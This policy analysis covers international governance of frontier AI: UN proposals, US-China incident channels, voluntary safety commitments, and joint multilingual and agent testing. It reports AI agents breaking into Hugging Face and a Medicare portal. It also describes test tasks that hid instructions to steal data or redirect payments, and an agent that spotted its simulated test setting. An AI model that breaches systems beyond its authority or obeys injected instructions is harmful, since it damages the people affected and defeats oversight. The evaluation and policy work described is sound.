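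The spending gap is a bigger problem for plans to build a frontier model. Private investment in AI in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Brookings also expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match this dollar for dollar. Leicht's project would cost about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of those companies' capital spending. That might still pay for one competitive model, because the companies' spending also covers cloud services and several rival systems. But it is far more than governments have committed so far. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, for example, offers grants of £1 million to £9 million.

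Others reply that middle powers should compete at adopting AI instead. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that these countries can lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* likewise calls for Britain and Canada to deploy AI together, because each lacks scale alone. Focusing on adoption would cost far less and could bring benefits sooner. It would also make the terms of access more important, because a country that rebuilds its hospitals and tax offices around an American model has more to lose if Washington cuts off access.

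## The view that rules must include China and the United Nations

Even if middle powers acted together, they would still have to deal with whatever American and Chinese developers released. Supporters of a fourth view therefore conclude that both the United States and China must help write the rules on frontier models. They would prefer to do this through the United Nations, where nearly every state has a seat without needing an invitation.

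### Why leaving out a leading developer may only move the risk

If the G7 made every developer on its territory withhold models that could help someone build a biological weapon, a terrorist who couldn't get help from an American model could try a Chinese one of similar ability. The rule would do little except change which model the terrorist used. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download a copy and nobody can recall it.

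Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had used a Chinese model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The company used that model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. An attacker could choose the same model for the same reason.

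Rules that cover only some developers are also hard to maintain. Testing takes time and money, and companies that must do it will complain that foreign rivals do not. *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (Johnson, 2026) reports that President Trump already dismisses warnings about AI as a "hoax" that could let China catch up.

States that had no part in writing a rule also have less reason to follow it. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, objected to countries "banding together into a petty us-versus-them clique" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). He warned that such groups would leave the world with incompatible technical standards.

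The case for including China and the United Nations is strongest for dangers that a single careless developer could create for everyone, such as a model that helps make a pathogen or escapes its developer's control. It is weaker for rules that protect a country's own users, since Canada can insist on tests before its hospitals buy a model whatever China does. A rule that covers only some countries can also give governments more time to respond, because if the most capable models are American, a dangerous ability will probably appear first in a country that the rule covers.

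Governments have disagreed about China's place in international AI talks since the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The US commerce secretary and China's vice minister of science and technology sat together on stage there, but some delegates were unhappy that China had come, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Global adversaries and allies reach first agreement on containing AI risks*.

### What the September call asks for

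The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, begun by Finland and Norway, makes three requests in the text that the President of the Republic of Finland published:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
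- UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first request is addressed to companies, but only a government can make a test mandatory. The government with authority over most frontier developers did not sign.

The third and most ambitious request is for states to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, which might be the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help. They would decide what to do before other developers reached the same point. The call does not specify any thresholds, who would judge that a model had crossed one, or what the assembled states could order. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call also creates no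 agency or compulsory testing regime. Governments that promise only to "explore" an institution can sign without agreeing on these points.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed international AI body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the Security Council, which decides how to respond. A similar AI agency would therefore need inspectors able to detect violations and a Council willing to act on their reports.

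### Why Singapore and Australia joined

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong joined because the risks cross borders and he wanted more countries to help manage them. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said practical work must back up international cooperation, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. She cited Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which helps develop evaluation tools. A UN process suits Singapore because its seat would not depend on a G7 presidency.

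Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, argued that middle powers have a responsibility to play a stronger role. In his General Assembly speech, he said the UN's mission could not be left to great powers alone or "subcontracted to the world's richest companies", according to Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026). But he does not think middle powers can replace the United States and China. He wants those two countries to agree on a pact similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, Information Age reported in *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*.

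On 23 September, two days after the call's launch, Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. The agent reached public and non-public files, but investigators had found no sign that it opened patients' records. According to ABC Color's *Albanese reclama ante la ONU "salvaguardas" para la IA* (2026), the government objected that OpenAI had taken months to report the breach. Albanese did not present the breach as his reason for signing, but it shows why a country without a frontier developer would want shared incident reports.

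Albanese also had a diplomatic motive. Australia is campaigning for a UN Security Council seat for 2029–2030, and he is using the country's work on AI risks to support the bid, as The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) noted.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

The Security Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023. France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called another meeting, which Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired. Besides Delangue, the Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

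Altman, Amodei and Bengio all wanted governments to share reports of AI incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and for agreements promoting AI that is safe by design. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another of new vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to test models and verify claims about them.

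The governments disagreed more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". He wanted bodies such as the Council to share best practices so that each country could build its own expertise. Fu Cong called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. France wanted countries to write rules together within the UN, while Russia's representative said that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

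RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported that the meeting ended without an agreement. The Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. The American position makes a binding resolution on frontier models very unlikely.

The United States is harder to bring into a UN agreement than China, although the argument is usually about whether to admit China. China has favoured UN talks for some time. In September 2025 its vice foreign minister told the Security Council that the world urgently needed consensus on governing AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). But China gives up little by supporting talks while the United States refuses to negotiate. Offering foreign evaluators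 access to unreleased Chinese models would be better evidence that China would accept limits, but it does not appear to have done so.

### Macron's proposed organisation

On 25 September, when he received Pope Leo XIV at the Élysée Palace, President Emmanuel Macron went further than the September call. He called for an international organisation, according to Noovo Info's *IA* (2026). The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing Agence France-Presse, reported that the organisation would aim to prevent a loss of control and to keep the best models from ending up in the hands of a few people who would decide for all humanity.

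He did not specify the organisation's members or powers in those reported remarks. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a left-wing French presidential candidate, welcomed the idea as similar to proposals from the Pope, China and about 20 other states. Olivier Faure, the Socialist leader, suggested expert reviews and meetings of heads of state, modelled on the UN's climate panel and climate conferences. He also wanted a French agency to test AI systems before they reach the market, as regulators do with medicines.

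Macron has more than one aim. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that he told the General Assembly every region should develop its own computing power and language models and be able to audit the systems it uses. He also said France intended to compete at the frontier. An international organisation could help France examine American models, but it would also have to examine France's own.

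By November, Macron's priorities were narrower, and governments could pursue all of them without founding an organisation. After the Paris talks, he said the participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026).

### What the UN's two AI bodies can do

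The General Assembly has already created two bodies for civilian AI. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, assesses research so that all countries can work from the same evidence. The panel published its first brief, on loss of human control, in September, about a year after the Assembly created the panel. The panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to The Straits Times.

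The panel has no power to inspect developers, so its knowledge of unreleased models depends on what experts from frontier companies and AI safety institutes choose to share. Secretary-General António Guterres has encouraged these experts to work with the panel. President Lula of Brazil complained to the General Assembly that a handful of technology companies were bypassing both the UN and the panel.

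The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum where every country can discuss policy. It can help governments find common ground but cannot pass binding rules.

Guterres wants states to build on both. On 24 November he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These are still requests, and the United States has rejected most of what they would require.

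### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. Before Trump received President Xi Jinping on 24 September, officials from the two countries discussed a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. At the White House, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

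On 25 September the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November. Neither government appears to have published results from that exchange, or rules for using the channel, by early December.

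Such a channel could be useful even if the two countries agree on nothing else. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese electricity network during a test, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Washington could use the channel to explain that the company had lost control of its agents and to give Chinese engineers details that would help stop them. But Washington could do this only if it knew about the break-in. OpenAI took months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a similar delay in telling Washington would make the channel useless in an emergency.

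The United States and China have reached a narrow agreement on AI before. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either country to accept inspections or slow its AI developers.

### What a deal between the two powers would mean for the G7

If the United States and China agreed on terms, the other G7 members could benefit without having had any say. An agreement on when to hold back a dangerous model would cover most of the developers those members worry about. Reliable warnings would also reduce the chance of an accident turning into a conflict involving American allies.

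However, the terms might not suit those allies. The United States and China could set the threshold for a national security incident too high to cover a break-in at a foreign hospital or a government website. They could also share their warnings only with each other. Canada or Japan would then need a separate promise from Washington to pass on anything that affected them, and Australia and Singapore, as guests rather than members of the G7, would have even less direct access.

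The G7 could still turn a two-country deal into a wider agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty developed partly in this way. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, and other states then won changes, including a commitment to negotiate on disarmament. G7 members could do the same with AI if they agreed in advance on the changes they wanted, though the United States, as G7 chair in 2027, may not want to reopen its own deal.

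Britain's G20 presidency that year offers another way to widen a deal between the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, as does Australia. Singapore does not, but it has often attended as a guest. The G20 has a weak record on AI, but it would let other governments discuss the deal with both of the countries that made it.

### Can anyone check, and would talks only buy time?

The main objection to rules that include China is that nobody could be sure China was following them, though China could say the same of the United States. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but an AI model is a file that a developer can copy, hide or change after a test. Inspectors might count the chips in a data centre, but companies can use the same chips to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers. To find out which they were doing, inspectors would need access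 to records and software that companies and governments guard closely.

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them. The convention still has no inspectors. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would have the same weakness unless states added a way to check compliance.

A rival could also use talks to gain time. If the United States made its developers pause during talks and China did not, Chinese companies could catch up. This is a good reason to refuse a pause that nobody can verify, but not to refuse talks, because the leading country can keep developing AI while it negotiates. The incident channel does not require either side to pause.

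The amount of verification an agreement needs depends on what states agree to do. A limit on AI training needs close inspection because a state that cheats could gain a large advantage. An agreement to warn other states about incidents needs much less, since a country that hides a runaway system may need help to stop it. States could begin with warnings and add limits once they have better methods of inspection.

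The objection that the UN is slow is harder to answer. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 Guterres was still asking them to launch negotiations on a binding treaty. If Russia's demand for consensus were met, any one government could delay a text on frontier models in the same way. The scientific panel worked much faster, but experts can publish a warning without asking governments to give anything up.

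### Beginning among democracies and widening later

Democracies could avoid the delay by agreeing on rules first and admitting other countries later. Within months, they could compare tests and write a common form for reporting incidents, then offer both to China after learning how well they work. Members of a small group could also share sensitive results with each other that they would not give to a rival.

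China might treat the finished rules as an American product. Whether it would join probably depends on what the founders put in them. Chinese researchers could use and criticise a published testing method, but a membership agreement that also restricts chip sales to China, as Amodei reportedly proposed at Evian, would give Beijing a strong reason to stay out.

A group of democracies could keep its chip export controls and still invite Chinese scientists to discuss incident definitions from the start. During the Cold War, Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union while the United States negotiated arms control with it. China might refuse as long as the controls remained, but the group would lose little by asking, and Chinese comments could reach the drafters before they had fixed the wording.

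## Whether voluntary commitments change what developers do

Nearly everything countries have agreed internationally on frontier AI so far rests on promises that no court can enforce. Such promises are still worth having if they lead developers to do something they would otherwise have skipped. The best evidence comes from commitments that AI companies made in 2023 and 2024, because researchers have had time to check them. Many companies published more about their plans, but there is much less evidence on whether they built or released any model differently.

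### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. (METR is an American organisation that tests frontier models.) *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main promises, which were to:

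- assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- explain what the company would do if a model reached a threshold;
- not develop or release a model at all if the company could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy explaining how it would do all this, by the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025.

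Keeping a promise to hold back a model could be very expensive, because a company might have to abandon a product after paying to train it. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and one that sets them high enough will never have to hold back a model.

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025. Several did so in the last days before the deadline, which suggests that they published because of their commitment. NVIDIA seems to have been late, since it was missing from an earlier version of METR's list.

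Sources differ on how many companies broke their promise to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI in China, Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral AI in France, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The other two in the count of eight are IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices. Stelling, Murray and colleagues noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

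### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the French research group SaferAI examined what the twelve published frameworks require of the companies that wrote them. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and assigning responsibility for them within the company. One criterion is whether a company has stated the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. They scored every framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

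The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, while Google DeepMind scored 20% and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Companies did relatively well at explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% on that criterion. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, so most companies could have promised far more without going beyond what competitors had already put in writing.

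The scores are low partly because the benchmark uses practices that aviation and nuclear power developed over decades. The rankings also depend on the method. Meta scored 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind, but received only 5% from AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

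The study also has a more basic limit, which is that it scores documents. A company may be more careful than its framework requires, or it may ignore the framework. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI's draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and the company released Grok 4 even though it exceeded the ones for cyber attack. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

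A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Some revision is sensible when models change this quickly, but a company can also use revisions to remove a promise just as it becomes hard to keep. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Stelling and colleagues had already found several companies measuring their risks against those of competitors, and warned that this could allow standards to fall across the industry.

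Outside reviewers could at least establish whether a company follows the current version of its safety framework. This is difficult when the commitments are vague, because reviewers can disagree about what counts as keeping them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes a remedy from finance: turning each commitment into specific controls before the review begins. Two of the twelve companies have firmly promised outside reviews. G42 promised annual external audits, and Anthropic promised roughly annual reviews, though only of whether it had followed its own procedures. A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had assessed a model on time without judging the quality of the assessment.

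### The promises made to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, the White House obtained eight commitments from 16 companies, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft, and share information about risks with governments. A study of these older commitments examined everything the companies had published about their practices, not just their safety frameworks.

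In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

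The average score was 53%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, which had joined last. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit only the lower figure.) The average was highest, at 92%, for marking AI-generated images and audio, but many companies got full marks there because they had no image or audio models.

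A low score may mean that a company disclosed little, which is reasonable for information about how it guards against theft. High scores are also hard to interpret. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the most willing companies may have promised what they were already doing or planning. The study has no scores from before the commitments, so it cannot show how much any company changed.

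One of its findings does concern what companies did. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly, so officials no longer had to rely entirely on what the companies wrote. None of the other 14 companies scored the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Companies can also easily withdraw voluntary access, as the British institute found with Anthropic in 2026.

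### What developers report to the OECD

Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report on what they have done to meet each commitment. The Hiroshima reporting framework gives them a standard way to do so. Developers describe how they follow the G7's code of conduct, and the OECD publishes their answers on its website. The framework formally began operating in February 2025. The OECD published the first 19 organisations' answers that April, and by October 2026 the total was 31 under version 2.0, according to 春夏冬.

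Japan attracted more foreign developers in the second round, but the number of Japanese organisations stayed at seven.

The number of reporting organisations, 31, is a poor guide to how much of the frontier the reports cover, because most of them cannot be frontier developers. One missing frontier developer would matter more than a dozen additional reports from smaller firms. A developer that does not report breaks no promise, because companies have not signed the G7 code, unlike the White House commitments.

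Publishing an answer could still affect conduct indirectly. A bank choosing between two models could compare how their developers handle incidents, and an employee who knew that an answer was false could challenge it. But the framework relies on developers' own accounts, and they can satisfy it by honestly describing weak safeguards. The rise from 19 to 31 is therefore a change in reporting. To show that conduct changed, researchers would need evidence, for example, that companies began using outside testers after their first report while similar companies that did not report made no such change.

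### What the Paris Call asks of its signatories

Governments and companies both endorsed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The French presidency described it as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). That description overstates the declaration's novelty, because companies had already made commitments in Seoul. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands mixes firm promises with much looser ones, and outsiders could check only some of them.

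| Subject | What the signatories agreed | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | Governments, researchers and developers will establish one, supported by shared standards and tools | Whether it exists. There is no deadline, so it can never be late |
| Publication of findings | Signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Whether the repository exists and who contributes, but not whether the findings left out were really sensitive |
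| Disclosure | Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Whether a disclosure appears. Judging whether it is complete would take access to the model and company records |
| Independent evaluation | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Whether a published evaluation took place. A developer that refuses one can call it inappropriate |
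| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers will be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | Almost nothing without an inspection or a demonstration |
| Incident alerts | Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents | Very little, because nobody has promised to report a particular incident by a particular time |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | Whether a channel exists. Only actual cases would show whether it protects people |
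| Large-scale damage | Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible, including across borders | Whether a government changes its law, though none has promised a particular change |

The promise of a repository is the easiest to check, and the repository could help countries that did not sign. Evaluators in Singapore or Australia could use its testing tools and compare results without access to the models. Its value would depend on how much the signatories withheld.

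The shutdown clause deals most directly with what developers do. It extends to training and internal use, when outsiders usually cannot observe the model. This matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. However, the clause applies only to operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Users can also strip the safeguards from those copies, which the text calls "abliteration". The developers acknowledged that risk and the importance of addressing it, but did not say what they would do.

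The clause on independent evaluation has a second qualification: a developer's support should be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never admitted outside evaluators could argue that it may keep excluding them. Elsewhere, the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with credible third-party evaluation. That promise is stronger, but it has no effect in a country whose authorities have not set or recognised any standards.

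The passage on alerts would have done little to help Australia, which waited months for OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. The signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Until they agree, a company can decide whether an incident is serious and how soon to report it.

The published versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ on verification. The Élysée's version and the Dutch version include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the version posted by the Prime Minister of Canada omits the word. Canada may have posted an earlier draft.

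The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit questioned how effective the commitments could be without them. None of the four appears to have joined by early December. Amazon and xAI did not sign either. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks after Seoul, so they evidently do not object to every voluntary commitment. Mistral missed the Seoul deadline but signed in Paris.

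### Does the Paris Call need shared limits?

The French AI safety group CeSIA criticised the Paris Call as too weak, Stanciuc reported. The text sets no shared limits on risk and no penalties. A common evaluation framework might show how well a model can attack computer networks, but the signatories have not agreed what result would make the model too dangerous to release.

In this respect the Paris text requires less than the Seoul commitments, which at least required each company to set its own thresholds and to stop if it could not stay below them. Companies that signed both texts have still made the earlier promise. Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia signed only the Paris text, so they have not promised to set any thresholds.

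Before the Paris meeting, CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* called for an agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy, which would help to set common red lines and check that developers respected them. CeSIA expected companies to abandon, get round or ignore voluntary principles. The record after Seoul partly supports this prediction. xAI released a model that exceeded the thresholds in its own draft, and six companies published no framework. But twelve companies published one, including most of the leading American developers, and critics can now hold them to specific published commitments.

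Defenders of voluntary texts reply that such texts can prepare the way for law by letting companies try different methods before legislators choose one. Stelling and colleagues point out that once one company commits to a measure, its competitors find it harder to claim that the measure is impractical. SaferAI endorsed the Paris Call even though it had given most companies' frameworks low marks.

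Regulation does not always follow voluntary commitments. The companies that signed the White House commitments intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump then revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which left the commitments in place without the policy that had accompanied them.

### When a promise became a legal duty

Safety frameworks are a better test of the reply, because California has made them law. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, and the Seoul signatories agreed to do the same the following year. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's code of practice also requires its signatories to give regulators a framework.

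This supports the claim that voluntary practice can lay the groundwork for law. California could use an existing kind of document and extend the duty to large developers that had never made the promise. It also introduced a penalty for breaking such a promise.

But the law kept a weakness of the voluntary version, because each company still writes the framework that California will judge it by. A company that promises very little runs less risk of a fine than one that makes detailed commitments. The law may therefore discourage the most useful promises, even as it makes existing ones more credible. It is also unclear what would violate a framework that says only that the company "may consider" a pause.

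Anthropic's response may be an early sign of this. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework while keeping its voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic may have had other reasons for separating the two, but the arrangement shows that a company could meet a legal duty with one document and keep its more ambitious promises in another.

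Besides holding a company to its own commitments, the European Commission can have models evaluated, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* explains. CeSIA doubts that the Commission will use these powers, and in July it joined six other European organisations and several leading researchers in an open letter to the Commission's president.

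To use such powers well, a regulator has to know more than what a company writes. If a framework rules out releasing a model with a certain ability to attack computer networks, someone must be able to measure that ability, and the company must give them access to the model before release.

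## Whether countries can test frontier models together

Few governments have the specialists or the access to test frontier models alone. Nine countries and the EU share some of the work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have agreed on part of a common method and jointly tested several models, almost all of which anyone can download. Each government still has to arrange its own access to unreleased models.

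### Who belongs to the network

The United States launched the group in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became its first chair, as the American standards body ANSI reported in *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members adopted its present name and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Dropping the word "safety" may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, since the American institute has dropped it too and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

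The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy belong to the G7 but are represented in the network only through the EU. Singapore and Australia are full members and do not need an invitation from the G7 presidency to take part. In October the G7 digital ministers, meeting without either country, named the network among the bodies whose work they could use. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, signed in Paris on 9 November and published under that title by the Government of the Netherlands, also envisages the network making test methods and results easier to compare across regions.

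American participation has been uneven. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which examines every member's role, reports that the United States did not take part in the latest joint exercise. But the country still belongs to the network, and its standards agency, NIST, has published the members' agreed practices for automated tests in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

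### The three joint exercises

The members have published three joint testing exercises. They mainly wanted to improve how they test models, so the scores are only a rough guide to how safe the models were.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore for fraud and leaks of sensitive information; United Kingdom for cybersecurity |
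| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models in each part |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages | Requests in ten languages, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | 156 fraud and leak tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking puzzles |
| Comparison | Three institutes ran the mathematics and reading tests separately, then compared scores, code and logs | Singapore ran every language, and people checked an AI grader's verdicts | Singapore ran every language, and people checked two AI graders; three members ran the hacking tests with different settings |

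In the languages exercise, Singapore's institute ran the tests on its own software, Moonshot, and wrote the instructions for graders, as Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. (*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also lists Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders of the exercise.) The other institutes helped translate more than 6,000 prompts and graded answers in languages they knew. Canada, for example, took Cantonese and Farsi.

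The graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Both models were usually a little less safe in other languages than in English, with a gap of no more than about 10–15%. They were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them safely. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

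Agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to complete a task, did much worse. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's tests of how agents handle fraud and sensitive information. Some requests were harmful, such as to find a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send the user's money to someone else. Some were unclear, such as to send information to a person when the address book held two people with that name.

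The two agents passed 46% and 23% of these tasks on average. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly, so not every failure was dangerous. Singapore's evaluators built simulated tools to avoid real harm, and a few agents detected the simulation. One of them created a fake identity for an official application and advised the user to use such simulations responsibly.

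The cybersecurity part tested whether agents could solve hacking puzzles. The EU's AI Office, Britain and Australia ran these tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the AI Office's role. The testers changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the score. The choice of puzzle set mattered most. Removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text it could process barely helped.

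Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no later published exercise, so the network has published no joint test of the models that alarmed governments that year, such as Mythos.

### Why the same test can give different results

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics test. The model scored 96.4% in the American run, 94.8% in the British run and 89.9% in the Singaporean run. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the three teams shared their code and the model's answers to find out why the scores differed.

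The causes were technical. The teams had set different limits on how much the model could write, and their software extracted its final answer in different ways. A limit that is too low can cut a model off before it reaches an answer, and a grading program can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. After the teams fixed the problem, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, although the model was no better at mathematics than before.

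The reading test produced a larger gap, though no team made a mistake. On a standard measure of accuracy, the model scored 73.3 in the British test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. The Americans gave more detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step. If a law had required safeguards for any model scoring above 80, only the American result would have triggered them.

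The right score depends on the purpose of the test. Testing with basic instructions may show what an ordinary user would get. A government worried about a skilled attacker needs to know the most the model can do, so its evaluators should work hard to get the best performance out of it.

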